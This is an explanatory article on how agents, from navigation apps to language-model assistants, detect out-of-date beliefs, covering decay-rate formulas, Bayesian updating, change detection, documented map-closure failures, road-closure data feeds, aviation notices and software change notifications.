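# How acting agents can detect that their picture of the world is out of date

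## What it means for an agent's picture to be out of date

Anything that acts on stored information depends on the world not having changed since the information was stored. A driver with a navigation app depends on a road map, and a self-driving car depends on a far more detailed one. A language-model agent (a program that uses a language model to choose actions and call tools such as databases, websites or code) depends on its training data and on notes from earlier sessions. All of them can fail when something changes and they receive no notice of it. Road navigation is the best-documented case.

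A belief is stale if it was true when it was recorded but is no longer true. For example, a driver's app may still show a road as open an hour after it closed. The map was correct when it was made, and the road stayed open for years afterwards.

The same driver could be wrong about the road in other ways. The map might have no information about it, which is ignorance. The driver might think the "road closed" sign refers to the side street, which is misperception. Or a resident tired of through traffic might have filed a false report, which is deception. These errors have different remedies. An agent can fix ignorance by looking the fact up once, and can guard against deception by checking who sent the report. When a belief is stale, the original observation and its source may both be sound, so rechecking them won't reveal the error. The agent needs to look at the road again or hear from someone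 who has looked recently.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe a software version of the closed road. To pay a friend back for dinner, an assistant looks up the friend's phone number, finds the payment account linked to it, sends the money and saves a note of the account. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the assistant is asked to pay the friend, it retrieves its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. This happens even though the model invented nothing, the search returned the right note, and nobody tampered with the note, which is a separate problem known as memory poisoning.

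Inspecting the note more carefully would not have helped. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) compares a world in which the record behind a memory still stands with one in which a later record has replaced it, and the line in the agent's memory is identical in both. Whether a note is stale depends on both what it says and the current state of the world, and the agent's memory contains only the note.

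Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) draw a related distinction for databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. They use "update" for bringing a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argue that the two need different logical rules. The distinction also matters in practice. If an entry on a driver's map was wrong from the start, the driver has reason to distrust the mapmaker's other entries. If the entry was once right but is now out of date, the driver should instead suspect other entries of the same kind and age, whoever made them.

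Age alone does not make a belief stale. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposes a measure for systems that monitor a remote source. Its penalty stays at zero while the monitor's estimate is right, however old the last update is, and starts to grow only once the source has changed. A twenty-year-old map entry for a motorway can be more accurate than an hour-old entry for a street where a water main has since burst.

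An unannounced change is a change in the world for which the agent receives no message, version number or error. Whether a change is unannounced depends on the agent. The city may have published the closure that morning, but if the app does not read the city's notices, the change is unannounced for this driver. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) stress in *STALE* that a person's circumstances can also change without anyone in the conversation saying so outright.

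### How fast facts go out of date

An agent that receives no new information can still take account of the time that has passed. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, noted that most planning programs of the day assumed by default that a statement, once true, stays true until something makes it false. Their counterexample is a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can be fairly sure that the paper will be gone on the next ride, without knowing who will take it or when. They replaced the default rule with a separate rate of decay for each kind of fact.

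That rate is the hazard rate, written h here: how often, per unit of time, a fact of a given kind stops being true. Suppose that h is constant and that the fact changes only once. Cut the time t since the last observation into n short slices. The fact survives each slice with probability of about 1 - ht/n, and it survives all of them with probability (1 - ht/n)^n, which approaches exp(-ht) as the slices get shorter. The chance that the fact has changed is therefore

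P(changed by time t) = 1 - exp(-ht)

In one of Dean and Kanazawa's examples, the probability that a lorry is still waiting at a factory dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, a hazard rate of about 0.2 per hour. The chance that the lorry has left is 19% an hour after the last sighting and 56% after four hours.

Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derive the same expression for copies of web pages, assuming that a page changes at random times but at a steady average rate. They report that data collected from 270 websites over more than four months fit this assumption well. Under it, a day-old copy of a page that changes once a day on average has a 63% probability of being out of date. The probability is below 100% because the page changes several times on some days and not at all on others.

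The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the rate h is constant. Roadworks tend to start on particular days, and when h varies, the product ht is replaced by the total hazard accumulated since the last observation, as the statistics tutorial *Survival modeling* explains. The second is that the fact changes only once, which matters a great deal for closures because closed roads reopen. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) gives the version for facts that can change back. If a fact stops being true at rate h and returns to its recorded state at rate m, the chance that it is currently false levels off at h/(h + m) instead of climbing towards 1.

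Suppose a road closes once in 100 days on average and reopens after about a day. If the last record of the road as open is 100 days old, the single-change formula gives a 63% chance that the road has closed at some point since. But the chance that it is closed today is only about 1%. The formula suits facts that stay changed, such as a new lane layout or a reassigned phone number. For conditions that come and go, it gives the chance that the record has been wrong at some point, while a driver usually wants to know whether it is wrong now.

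### Why plans go stale faster than facts

A route depends on several beliefs, and it is out of date if any one of them is false. If it depends on n independent facts, each with hazard rate h, the chance that all of them still hold after time t is exp(-nht), and the chance that at least one has changed is 1 - exp(-nht). The route's hazard rate is therefore n times that of any single fact.

Road data show how large this effect can be. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) used five months of data from a fleet of test vehicles to estimate how often HD maps, the stored maps of lanes, crossings and signs that self-driving vehicles carry, go out of date. They divided six American cities into tiles of 30 by 30 metres and counted the tiles in which the lane geometry or a crosswalk had changed, leaving out tiles that the fleet had visited fewer than five times. The second column below gives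 their figures. The other two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that tiles change independently.

| City | Chance that a tile changed in five months | At least one change on a 3 km route (100 tiles) | At least one change on a 30 km route (1,000 tiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0.68% | 49% | 99.9% |
| Detroit | 0.56% | 43% | 99.6% |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.46% | 37% | 99.0% |
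| Miami | 0.38% | 32% | 98% |
| Austin | 0.09% | 9% | 59% |
| Palo Alto | 0.07% | 7% | 50% |

In Pittsburgh, then, a 30-kilometre route is almost certain to contain a change, even though any one tile is more than 99% likely to be unchanged. With a map only a week old, the same route has about a 27% chance of containing a change.

Lambert and Hays counted permanent changes to lanes and crosswalks on city streets. They deliberately left out construction zones and blocked roads, which they describe as far more frequent, so the table understates how often something on a route has changed. It also overstates how often a change disrupts the trip, since a repainted lane line rarely stops anyone from arriving.

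Assuming that tiles change independently also raises the estimates. Changes to lanes usually run along a chain of lane segments, often for tens or hundreds of metres, so changed tiles come in clusters. If every change covered ten tiles in a row, the chance for the 1,000-tile route in Pittsburgh would drop from 99.9% to about one half. The true figure presumably lies in between, far above the 0.68% for a single tile. For software, Wu and colleagues calculate the chance that a stored instruction is stale in the same way, treating the instruction as suspect once any fact it depends on is suspect.

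### How evidence moves a belief

An agent can make a starting estimate from how much time has passed, then adjust it using evidence. Bayes' rule determines the size of the adjustment and is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the prior odds (before the evidence) times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds (after the evidence). The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

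Suppose that 1 road in 1,000 is closed at any moment, and that 80% of closed roads draw a closure report within the hour, while 0.4% of open roads draw one by mistake. A report is then 200 times likelier for a closed road than for an open one, so one report raises the odds that a road is closed from 1:999 to 200:999, a probability of about 17%.

Counting roads shows why the probability is only 17%. Among 100,000 roads, the 100 closed ones produce 80 reports of closure, and the 99,900 open ones produce about 400 false reports. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 200 again, making them 40,000 to 999, and raises the probability to about 98%. If the second driver is only repeating what the first one posted, the probability stays at 17%.

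The evidence itself can reach an agent from four directions:

- event feeds, which are streams of messages about changes from a body that causes or records them, such as a highway authority;
- other travellers, who file reports, or whose phones and vehicles send their positions and speeds as they move (probe data);
- the agent's own sensors, when what they pick up does not match the stored map;
- the results of the agent's own actions, when these do not fit its expectations.

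The absence of a report is also evidence, but its strength depends on whether anyone was in a position to report. With the figures above, a closed road goes unreported 20% of the time and an open one 99.6% of the time, so no report cuts the odds of a closure to a fifth, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. On a lane that nobody drives and no authority covers, there would be no report whether it was open or closed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should not change. A driver sees the same clear screen whether nothing has changed or nobody has reported a change, so an agent has to know whether anyone was watching to tell the two apart.

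The agent's own observations have similar gaps. Lambert and Hays note that a camera cannot see a lane marking whether another vehicle is hiding it or road crews have removed it, so they use distance measurements from a laser scanner to tell the two cases apart. The results of actions cover only what the agent does. Wu and colleagues observe that each use of a stored fact also tests it, so knowledge in constant use needs little other upkeep. Facts that the agent's routine tasks do not use go untested, and the chance that they are stale keeps rising until some task depends on them.

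### Why quick alarms are often false ones

Detection delay is the time between a change that makes a belief false and the moment the agent decides that the belief is doubtful. If the agent comes to doubt a belief that still holds, it has raised a false alarm. If it relies on a false belief it has never doubted, it has missed the change.

Detecting a change sooner usually means more false alarms, because early evidence of a change looks much like ordinary noise. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of the typical noise at measurement 500. The detector adds the logarithm of each measurement's likelihood ratio to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of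 2, the alarm comes 60 measurements after the change. A threshold of 1 would shorten that delay, but on this stream it causes a false alarm at measurement 112.

When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly ln(1/a)/D, where a is the rate of false alarms and D is the average amount of evidence that one observation provides after the change. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 2.3/D observations to the delay. In the survey's example D is 0.005, so the extra delay is about 460 measurements. If the average had shifted by one standard deviation of the noise, D would be 0.5 and the extra delay would be about five. The rule holds only "usually" because an agent with clearer evidence can have both fewer false alarms and a shorter delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a bound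 for a watch of fixed length, in which the delay also grows with the logarithm of that length.

A claim of fast detection means little without the false-alarm rate. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that reuse stored reasoning, compares alarms by their delay when each raises one false alarm per 10,000 uses of an item that still works. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm about a closed road sends the driver on a detour, while a missed closure means a drive to the barrier and back. When a missed change could lead to paying a stranger, a much more sensitive alarm is worth having.

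### Noticing a change and acting on it

Even after a prompt and correct alarm, the agent must decide what to do next. The driver who learns of the closure may still pick a worse road, and measurements of detection alone do not capture that mistake.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested the two abilities separately on a simulated frozen lake, a grid of 64 cells that an agent has to cross without stepping into a hole. The agent could see the current grid and also had a list from an earlier visit that marked each cell as safe or dangerous, but some cells had changed since. When the changes were clustered, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, died in 74% of attempts with the unedited list and 28% with no list. Removing the entries the model had flagged as stale reduced the death rate to 32%.

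Better detection would not have helped the agent much more. Perfect labels showing which entries were stale did not measurably improve its success. In the runs with clustered changes, the agent still walked into holes after finding and removing the outdated entries that marked them as safe. The grid was tiny and fully visible, and the experiment with perfect labels tested only one model, now dated, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other agents.

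## How navigation systems send drivers onto closed roads

A navigation app shows the driver one picture, but the information in it varies widely in age. A service such as Google Maps or Apple Maps has five layers:

- The base map holds the road network: which roads exist, how they join, and who may drive on them in which direction. Each entry is as old as the last check of that stretch, which may mean days or years.
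- Live speeds come from phones and vehicles on the road at that moment. They are minutes old on a busy road. On an empty lane there may be none, and the service then has to assume a typical speed.
- The closure layer lists temporary blockages, ideally with a place, a start and an end. An entry is as old as the last message about it.
- The route planner searches those three layers for the quickest way. It holds no information of its own, so it passes on whatever errors they contain.
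- The display shows the result. If the phone loses its connection, the driver may be following a route from before the closure.

Google says its map is updated "literally, every second of every day" (quoted in Hogg, 2024, *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council*). Even if that is true of the map as a whole, a particular lane can go unchecked for years. Google gathers changes from satellite images, its camera cars, users and local businesses, and Hogg notes that a few new steps are hard to see from a satellite.

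A driver's report of a crash or an obstacle normally expires unless other drivers confirm it, although McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, describes a fault that kept some reports on the map for days. Roads in the base map have no expiry date and stay until somebody removes them.

### Where the news of a closure gets lost

When a crew digs up a street to replace a sewer, four steps have to succeed before an app can steer a distant driver around it, and any of them can fail. Somebody has to publish the closure, the map company has to take in the notice, the company's record has to show the right stretch of road and the right dates, and the company has to act on it.

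Sometimes nobody publishes a road closure where a map company would find it. Edinburgh's council built steps into Greenside Lane and closed it to traffic. Apple Maps and Google Maps kept sending cars down it, and several got stuck around the turn of 2024. The council then wrote to both companies. Google told Hogg that it had corrected the map as soon as it learned of the change. If so, Google didn't know about the closure when the cars got stuck.

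One stranded delivery driver remembered using the lane before. That memory matched the map, but the match was no evidence that the lane was still drivable, because both dated from before the steps were built.

Road authorities do not always treat informing map companies as their job. In November 2022, someone complained to England's road authority that navigation apps were still using a slip road that had been shut for months, and that heavy vehicles were making dangerous U-turns as a result (National Highways, *Google maps and apple maps showing wrong info*, 2022). Eighteen days later, an anonymous reply read "You need to contact Google", and the complaint's status changed to "Fixed".

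The next summer, National Highways (2023) answered a complaint about a new roundabout by explaining that Google Maps usually lags behind new layouts and that the authority has no control over this. Instead, it used a road sign to tell drivers to ignore their satnavs and stay on the A30.

A map can also miss a closure that is public knowledge. In July 2026, Commercial Street in Pittsburgh was closed for work on a new bridge, with signs and marked detours. The state's transport department, PennDOT, learned over the weekend of 18 and 19 July that navigation services were directing drivers into the site, and it quickly reported the error. WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026) describes a test the following Tuesday, in which a reporter asked for directions between two community centres on opposite sides of the works. Apple Maps gave a route along the closed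 street. So did 511PA, a travel website that PennDOT itself runs, so news of the closure had apparently not been passed on within the department either.

The signs did not make up for the error. A resident estimated that about 40 cars drove between the "road closed" signs every 15 minutes on the Friday and Saturday. The resident also saw a truck get stuck while turning round and end up on the pavement.

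The third kind of loss happens when a map company records a closure but gets the place or time wrong. A sewer project in Coldstream, British Columbia, seems to be an example. The District of Coldstream's *Aberdeen Road Closure Begins Monday, February 2* announced that the road would be closed to through traffic, day and night, until 1 October 2026, though residents and emergency vehicles could still enter. Vernon Matters' *Google Maps showing incorrect routes around Aberdeen Rd. closure* (2026) reported that before the end of February, Google Maps was directing drivers across private land and open fields to reach four residential streets and a park. According to the district's second notice, *Aberdeen Road Closure Update*, the only legal way to reach all of these places was along Aberdeen Road from Highway 6.

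The district gave no cause, but the routes suggest one. If the closure had been missing from Google's data, the planner would have had no reason to route drivers off the road. Google's record probably marked Aberdeen Road as closed to everyone, including residents, so the planner used the next connection in the base map, which crossed a field. If so, the data included the closure but got its extent wrong. A record that can only mark a road as open or closed cannot represent a closure that exempts residents.

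### The bridge in Hickory

The fourth way that news of a closure can fail to reach drivers is for the map company to receive it and not act. This is the central claim in a lawsuit over the death of Philip Paxson, who drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, on 30 September 2022, when his car went into Snow Creek at a spot where the bridge had collapsed in 2013. He was driving home from his daughter's birthday party, in the dark and rain, on roads he did not know. His family says he was following a Google Maps route that led over the creek.

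Paxson's widow sued Google for negligence in Wake County Superior Court in September 2023, alleging that the company knew of the collapse and failed to update its navigation system, the Associated Press reported (Schoenbaum, 2023). The filing includes emails from a Hickory resident who used the map's "suggest an edit" function in September 2020 to warn that Google was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed by email that it had received the report and was reviewing it. The suit alleges that the company did nothing more. Paxson died nearly two years later.

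Other claims come only from the family's lawyers. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023) says that residents had repeatedly asked Google to correct the map, and that the map still showed the bridge as passable after Google learned of the death. Google expressed sympathy and said that its goal was accurate routing and that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

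The suit also accuses three other defendants, named as owners of the private road, of failing to put up proper barriers and warning signs. On a public road, an authority would normally have closed the bridge and issued a notice. If the complaint is right, there was no notice for Google to read and no barrier for Paxson to see, so the residents' messages were the main source of information about the bridge. The press covered the filing widely but does not seem to have reported any ruling, settlement or dismissal since, so the state of the case is unclear and the allegations remain unproven.

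### Open roads that the map shows as closed

The opposite error is a false closure. The largest documented case came in Germany on Thursday 29 May 2025, Ascension Day, the start of a four-day weekend for many Germans. Google Maps showed red dots marking closures on motorways around Berlin, Hamburg, Frankfurt and other cities. Drivers who left the motorways caused jams on other roads, and some called the police to ask what had happened. Police could not confirm the closures, according to Carsifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025), a report from the German news agency dpa. By the afternoon the map showed only real closures.

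A Google spokesperson first told a Berlin newspaper that the company's map information comes from outside providers, public sources and users, and that Google was looking into the problem. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) quotes the statement and notes that it did not rule out deliberate interference. Google later blamed "a technical issue that temporarily showed inaccurate road closures on the map", according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*.

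That explanation leaves out which source or program produced the closures, and why so many separate roads were affected at once. TechSpot reports that Apple Maps and Waze, a navigation app that Google also owns, showed the roads as open, so the fault probably lay within Google Maps and not in an official notice used by every service. Cars presumably kept moving on the "closed" motorways. If so, the live speeds contradicted the closure data for hours, and Google has not explained why Google Maps kept showing the roads as closed.

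From Friday 18 September 2026, Google Maps showed Scotland's A9 as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry, according to AutoSpies' *Google Maps Begins Routing Traffic Down UK One Lane Path* (2026). The road was open, but the app recommended a single-track road past the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig, where two-way traffic soon jammed. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, and others sped past houses, according to deCourville's *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (2026). Residents of the three villages could not leave their homes, according to Loupia's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (2026). Google said that it had fixed the problem but gave no cause, and users reported trouble for days afterwards.

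Further south on the A9, between Luncarty and Perth, roadworks began one April. The road stayed open throughout, but Google Maps showed it as closed and sent traffic through the village of Almondbank, according to The Courier's *Frustration as Google Maps diverts A9 traffic through Perthshire villages*. Most likely, a person or program mistook the roadworks for a closure.

A closure's end date can also be wrong. CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway* describes a non-existent closure on the Coquihalla Highway in British Columbia that the map listed in early July as lasting until 31 August. End dates normally prevent stale closures, because the entry disappears when the date passes, but this one would have kept a false entry on the map for eight weeks.

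An error in the base map can have the same effect without any closure record. In January 2022, a stretch of the Dutch A2 motorway between Utrecht and Amsterdam disappeared from Google's routes in one direction, and drivers took local roads until Google restored it. OECD's *Google Maps AI Glitch Removes Major Highway Segment* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the case.

### Which error costs more

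A navigation app that misses a closure harms the drivers who reach the barrier, but if it marks an open road as closed, it affects everyone who follows the app, diverting them all at once onto roads that may be too small for the traffic.

Suppose that 150 drivers an hour follow an app along a main road for three hours, 450 drivers in all. If the road is closed but the app shows it as open, each driver loses perhaps ten minutes turning back at the barrier, for a total of 75 hours. Now suppose that the road is open but the app shows it as closed. The detour is a narrow lane that can carry only 100 cars an hour, so the queue grows by 50 cars an hour. After three hours 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them needs 90 minutes to get through. Before the queue clears, the drivers lose a total of about 340 hours, not counting the extra distance. With 90 drivers an hour there would have been no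 queue, and the drivers would have lost only the time the longer drive takes.

If a false closure does about 4.5 times as much harm as a missed one, a service should divert traffic only when the road is at least 4.5 times as likely to be closed as open, a probability of about 82%. In the earlier example of closure reports, one report raised the probability of closure to 17% and a second, independent one raised it to 98%, so on this road the service should wait for the second report.

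The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion at the Hickory bridge. A detour around a quiet residential road delays a few drivers by a few minutes, while a missed closure with no barrier can kill, so a 17% chance that the bridge is gone would be far more than enough reason to route people another way. A company that acted on every suggested edit would let anyone with a grudge close a neighbour's street, but it could block the road provisionally while it checks, and a mistaken block on a quiet road does little harm. A single threshold for all roads will therefore be too low for motorways or too high for roads like this one.

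A missed closure can affect many drivers. If the Pittsburgh resident's estimate is roughly right, 160 cars an hour were using a closed street. The two errors can also occur together, because a detour moves traffic from a well-observed road to one the service has less data on. In September 2022, drivers stuck in a queue on the Coquihalla Highway followed a Google Maps detour to a washed-out logging road, and Global News reported that hundreds had to turn back. 9to5Google covered a similar case near Denver, in which a detour led roughly a hundred drivers onto a muddy private road.

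Drivers have a harder time noticing when an app marks an open road as closed than when it misses a real closure. A driver who reaches a barrier learns at once that the app is wrong and may report it, but one who follows a detour around an open road never sees that it was open. If the detour is jammed, the jam looks like the result of a closure. People who ignored the app or never used one are best placed to correct the error.

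### How often it happens

There seems to be no public count of disruptions caused by navigation systems. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen found no publicly available documentation, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, so they searched a news archive and found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023. Half of the disruptions were traffic jams, and a third were heavy vehicles on unsuitable roads. The search covered only English-language texts, so it would have missed most reports of the German motorway case even if that case had fallen within those years.

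The closest thing to a count of more serious accidents is an older collection of 158 news reports, each about a separate catastrophic incident involving a navigation device, in *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017). Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* puts the number of deaths at 52. Lin and colleagues found that missing data about road characteristics contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. In many of these cases the map probably never had the data, rather than having data that went out of date, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often closures go unrecorded.

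Both collections rely on newspaper reports, which skews the comparison between the two errors. Newspapers will cover a village full of stranded cars but not a driver who meets a barrier and turns round, so news archives probably undercount missed closures far more than false ones. The collections also can't give an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many closures the apps handle correctly each day. Google and Apple could estimate part of the answer from their own records of when they removed a false closure and how many routes had avoided the road until then. Neither seems to have published such a figure.

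## Official closure feeds and change notices for software agents

A road authority usually knows about a closure before anyone else because it ordered the closure. It can publish closures in an event feed, which can warn a navigation app about planned roadworks days before the barriers go up. Other travellers, sensors and failed trips reveal a closure only after the road has closed.

### From the road authority to the phone

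The U.S. Department of Transportation backs the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a voluntary specification that lets road authorities describe roadworks in a form any program can read. Each entry covers one stretch of road in one direction. A closure might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that no other closure has | Recognises later changes to the same closure |
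| Place | Mill Road, with the coordinates of both ends | Finds the same stretch on its own map |
| Direction | Northbound | Leaves the southbound side open |
| Start and end | 3 March, 08:00, to 7 March, 17:00 | Applies the closure between these times |
| Effect on traffic | All lanes closed | Routes around the works or only expects a delay |
| Status | Start not yet confirmed | Decides how far to trust the schedule |

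The last row matters because work may not follow its schedule. OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, which describes the feed from Ohio's traffic information service, lists separate flags for whether a person or device on site has confirmed that work has started or ended. *Schema Structure*, documentation from the roadway data company Rekor, treats a work zone's position as verified if a GPS device measured it on site. A related specification from ITS JPO, the US Department of Transportation's office for transport technology, adds a feed for crashes, natural disasters, special events and weather.

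The closure then reaches a driver in five steps:

1. The crew or the permit office enters the closure in the authority's own system.
2. That system adds it to the feed, a file that lists the authority's current and planned works.
3. The map company's program downloads the file at regular intervals and uses the identifiers to find new, changed and missing entries.
4. The program matches the coordinates to road segments in the company's own map and marks those segments as closed for the period given.
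5. The route planner stops using them, and phones receive a new route at their next update.

Waze for Cities, Waze's partner programme for public authorities, has its own feed format for much the same information. According to Waze, closures sent by feed or entered in its online map editor appear on the map within one to four minutes, while those sent by email can take up to two business days. A closure emailed on a Friday afternoon may therefore not appear until Tuesday afternoon. That is no problem for a street festival planned months ahead, but a crew repairing a burst water main may have left by then.

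Waze's figures count only the time after Waze receives an entry. If a crew closes a road at 9:00 and its office files the entry at 9:40, the feed adds a few minutes to a 40-minute delay. How promptly the office files matters more here than how fast the feed is.

Smaller authorities may lack the software to publish a feed. Esri, whose ArcGIS mapping software many local governments use, now lets them send closures from ArcGIS to Google Maps and Waze. Mitchell reports in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that more than 100 communities contribute closures this way. The United States alone has more than 38,000 counties, cities and townships, although many of them can share closures in other ways.

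The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2022/670, which has applied since January 2025, requires road authorities to publish data such as closures and roadworks in a standard format through a national access point, a public portal for transport data. It covers only data that an authority already holds in machine-readable form, so a town that records its closures on paper does not have to publish them.

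### How feeds go wrong

A feed contains only what somebody enters. Even with the best software available, Edinburgh's council could have found cars on its new steps if nobody had filed an entry. Private roads often have no authority to file entries for them, and the lawsuit says the road in Hickory is private. Incomplete entries can also be delayed. If a partner leaves out the cross street where a closure ends, for example, Waze sends the entry to its map editors for review before adding it to the map.

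Roadwork can fall behind its published schedule. Suppose an authority plans to close a road from Monday at 8:00 to Friday at 17:00, but rain delays the crew by a day. An app that follows the schedule diverts drivers from an open road all Monday, then sends them to a closed one from Friday evening until the work ends on Saturday. Ohio's flags let a program wait for confirmation before it diverts traffic from a main road, but this works only if somebody on site sends the confirmation. A program can also misread a correct schedule. Ohio's feed gives times in UTC, so a program that reads them as local time starts and ends every closure four or five hours late.

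Location errors arise because the authority and the map company use different maps. The company's program matches the authority's coordinates to the nearest road, and a service road may run ten metres from the motorway. If the program picks the wrong one, the map shows the open road as closed and the closed road as open. Authorities also differ in where they say a work zone begins. WZDx has a field for this, and Rekor lists values for positions based on cones, signs and junctions. If the first sign stands a kilometre before the first cone, the choice can determine whether an app also closes the last junction before the works.

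Crews have a strong reason to announce a closure, since they don't want cars in their work area, but little reason to announce that they have left. Waze reopens a road when the closure's end time passes, when the partner reports an early finish, or when its software detects a lot of driving on the closed road. The traffic check helps little on a quiet lane, where a forgotten closure can last until its end date.

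A new format can make a feed unreadable to existing programs. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that version 4.0 of WZDx broke backwards compatibility, so programs written for version 3 needed changes to read the new files. An unmodified program that skips unreadable entries instead of raising an error would find no closures.

The result is the same when the publishing server crashes or somebody switches off the export. An app that receives no messages cannot distinguish a dead feed from a quiet day, and the problem is worst for small places. Suppose any feed has a 0.5% chance of being dead on a given day. If a large city's feed sends an average of six messages a day at random times, a working feed would be silent for a whole day only 0.25% of the time. After one silent day, the chance that the feed is dead is about 67%. A small town's feed that sends an average of one message a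 week is silent on 87% of days even when it works, so after one silent day the chance that it is dead is only 0.6%. A dead feed would become the more likely explanation only after more than five weeks of silence.

### Making silence informative

Publishers can remove most of this ambiguity by adding a few things to the feed, the simplest of which is an expiry time. For example, a city might close Mill Road until 18:00 and extend the closure each afternoon while the work goes on. If the clerk forgets to report the reopening, the closure lapses that evening. But if the clerk forgets to extend the closure, the feed shows the road as open and drivers arrive at the barrier. For a collapsed bridge, the closure should stay until somebody confirms the repair.

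Sequence numbers let an app detect lost messages. An app that receives messages 41, 42 and 44 has missed number 43, which may have announced a bridge closure, and can ask for it to be resent. The gap shows only when a later message arrives, so if 43 was the last message of the week, the app won't notice the loss until the following week.

Publishers can close that gap with a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed, such as "last message: 43" once a minute. An app that has only reached 42 can then detect within a minute that it missed a message, and the absence of heartbeats indicates that the publisher or the connection has failed. If 1% of heartbeats go missing at random, an alarm after a single miss goes off falsely about 14 times a day. An alarm after three misses in a row goes off falsely about once in two years, but takes two minutes longer to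 detect a real failure.

An agent can use a timestamp to check whether a file-based feed is still being updated. Open Data Network's *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) v1.1 Feed Sample* shows a file from Arizona whose header gives the time of the feed's last update. If the file still has Friday's time on Monday, the feed has stopped updating.

Periodic full snapshots correct errors already in an agent's data. If an app misses Tuesday's message reopening Mill Road, that night's complete list of closures will not include the road, and the app will mark it as open. But a broken database could send an empty list, and a program that accepted it would mark every closed road in the county as open. One safeguard is to hold back any snapshot that removes more than, say, a third of the closures until a person has checked it. A similar limit on additions might have caught the false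 closures on German motorways in May 2025.

All of these measures test the system that distributes closures but not whether anyone is still entering them, so heartbeats continue even if the only clerk who does so has retired. A publisher can test more of the process by entering a dummy closure on a test road every day and checking that it reaches a phone.

### Notices to pilots

Aviation has used several of these measures for decades. Notices to pilots, known as NOTAMs, report closed runways, broken lights and restricted airspace. In the international format, each notice has a serial number, a place, a start and end time, and a code that marks it as new, a replacement or a cancellation. At least once a month, authorities also issue a checklist of the notices in force, which serves as a snapshot. If the end time is only an estimate, the notice stays in force until another one replaces or cancels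 it. If nobody issues one, a reopened runway stays listed as closed, which is safer than listing a closed runway as open.

On the afternoon of 10 January 2023, the American system stopped processing new notices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the failure and kept flights going overnight with a telephone hotline. The hotline could not handle the morning traffic, and at about 7:20 the FAA ordered airlines to hold all domestic departures. It lifted the order shortly before 9:00. About 1,300 flights were cancelled and 10,000 delayed that day. The FAA's preliminary review found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup.

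Most of the notices issued before the failure were presumably still true, but the FAA stopped departures because pilots had no reliable way to learn what had changed since the previous afternoon. A navigation service can't stop traffic when a feed fails, but it can mark closures from that feed as unconfirmed, rely more on other sources, and warn drivers on roads where a missed closure would be dangerous.

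A notice can also arrive and have no effect. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and climbed away just in time. One of the two parallel runways was closed and dark, so the crew mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway beside it for the open one. Their flight papers listed the closure on page 8 of 27.

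### Change notices for software agents

Software services have equivalents of closure feeds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to tools and data, defines several change notices. In the November 2025 version, an agent's program can subscribe to a resource, such as a file or a database record. When that resource changes, the server sends a notification with the resource's address, and the program fetches the new content. A server can also announce that its list of tools has changed.

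MCP makes change notices optional, and a notification gets no reply, so the server has no confirmation that anyone acted on it. Notifications reach only connected programs, so an assistant that runs for ten minutes a day will miss most changes unless it fetches everything again when it starts.

Webhooks can notify a subscriber of changes even when no agent is running. The subscriber gives a service a web address, and the service sends a message there when something happens. Some program has to receive the message and keep it for the agent's next session. If delivery fails, Stripe, a payments company, keeps trying for up to three days, while GitHub, which hosts software projects, does not retry automatically. A subscriber whose server is down for an hour can therefore miss GitHub's messages unless it checks the log of failed deliveries afterwards.

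With version numbers, the agent doesn't need to receive a message, but it does have to look up the current number. The service raises a record's number at each change, so a note based on version 7 of Anna's payment account becomes suspect once the record reaches version 8. Each number also has to cover the right amount of data. If a whole address book shares one version number, one friend's new address casts doubt on the notes about everyone else. Ren and Zhang tested a coarse check of this kind, which flagged a note as suspect whenever anything in the underlying data changed, and found a false-alarm rate of 41.3%.

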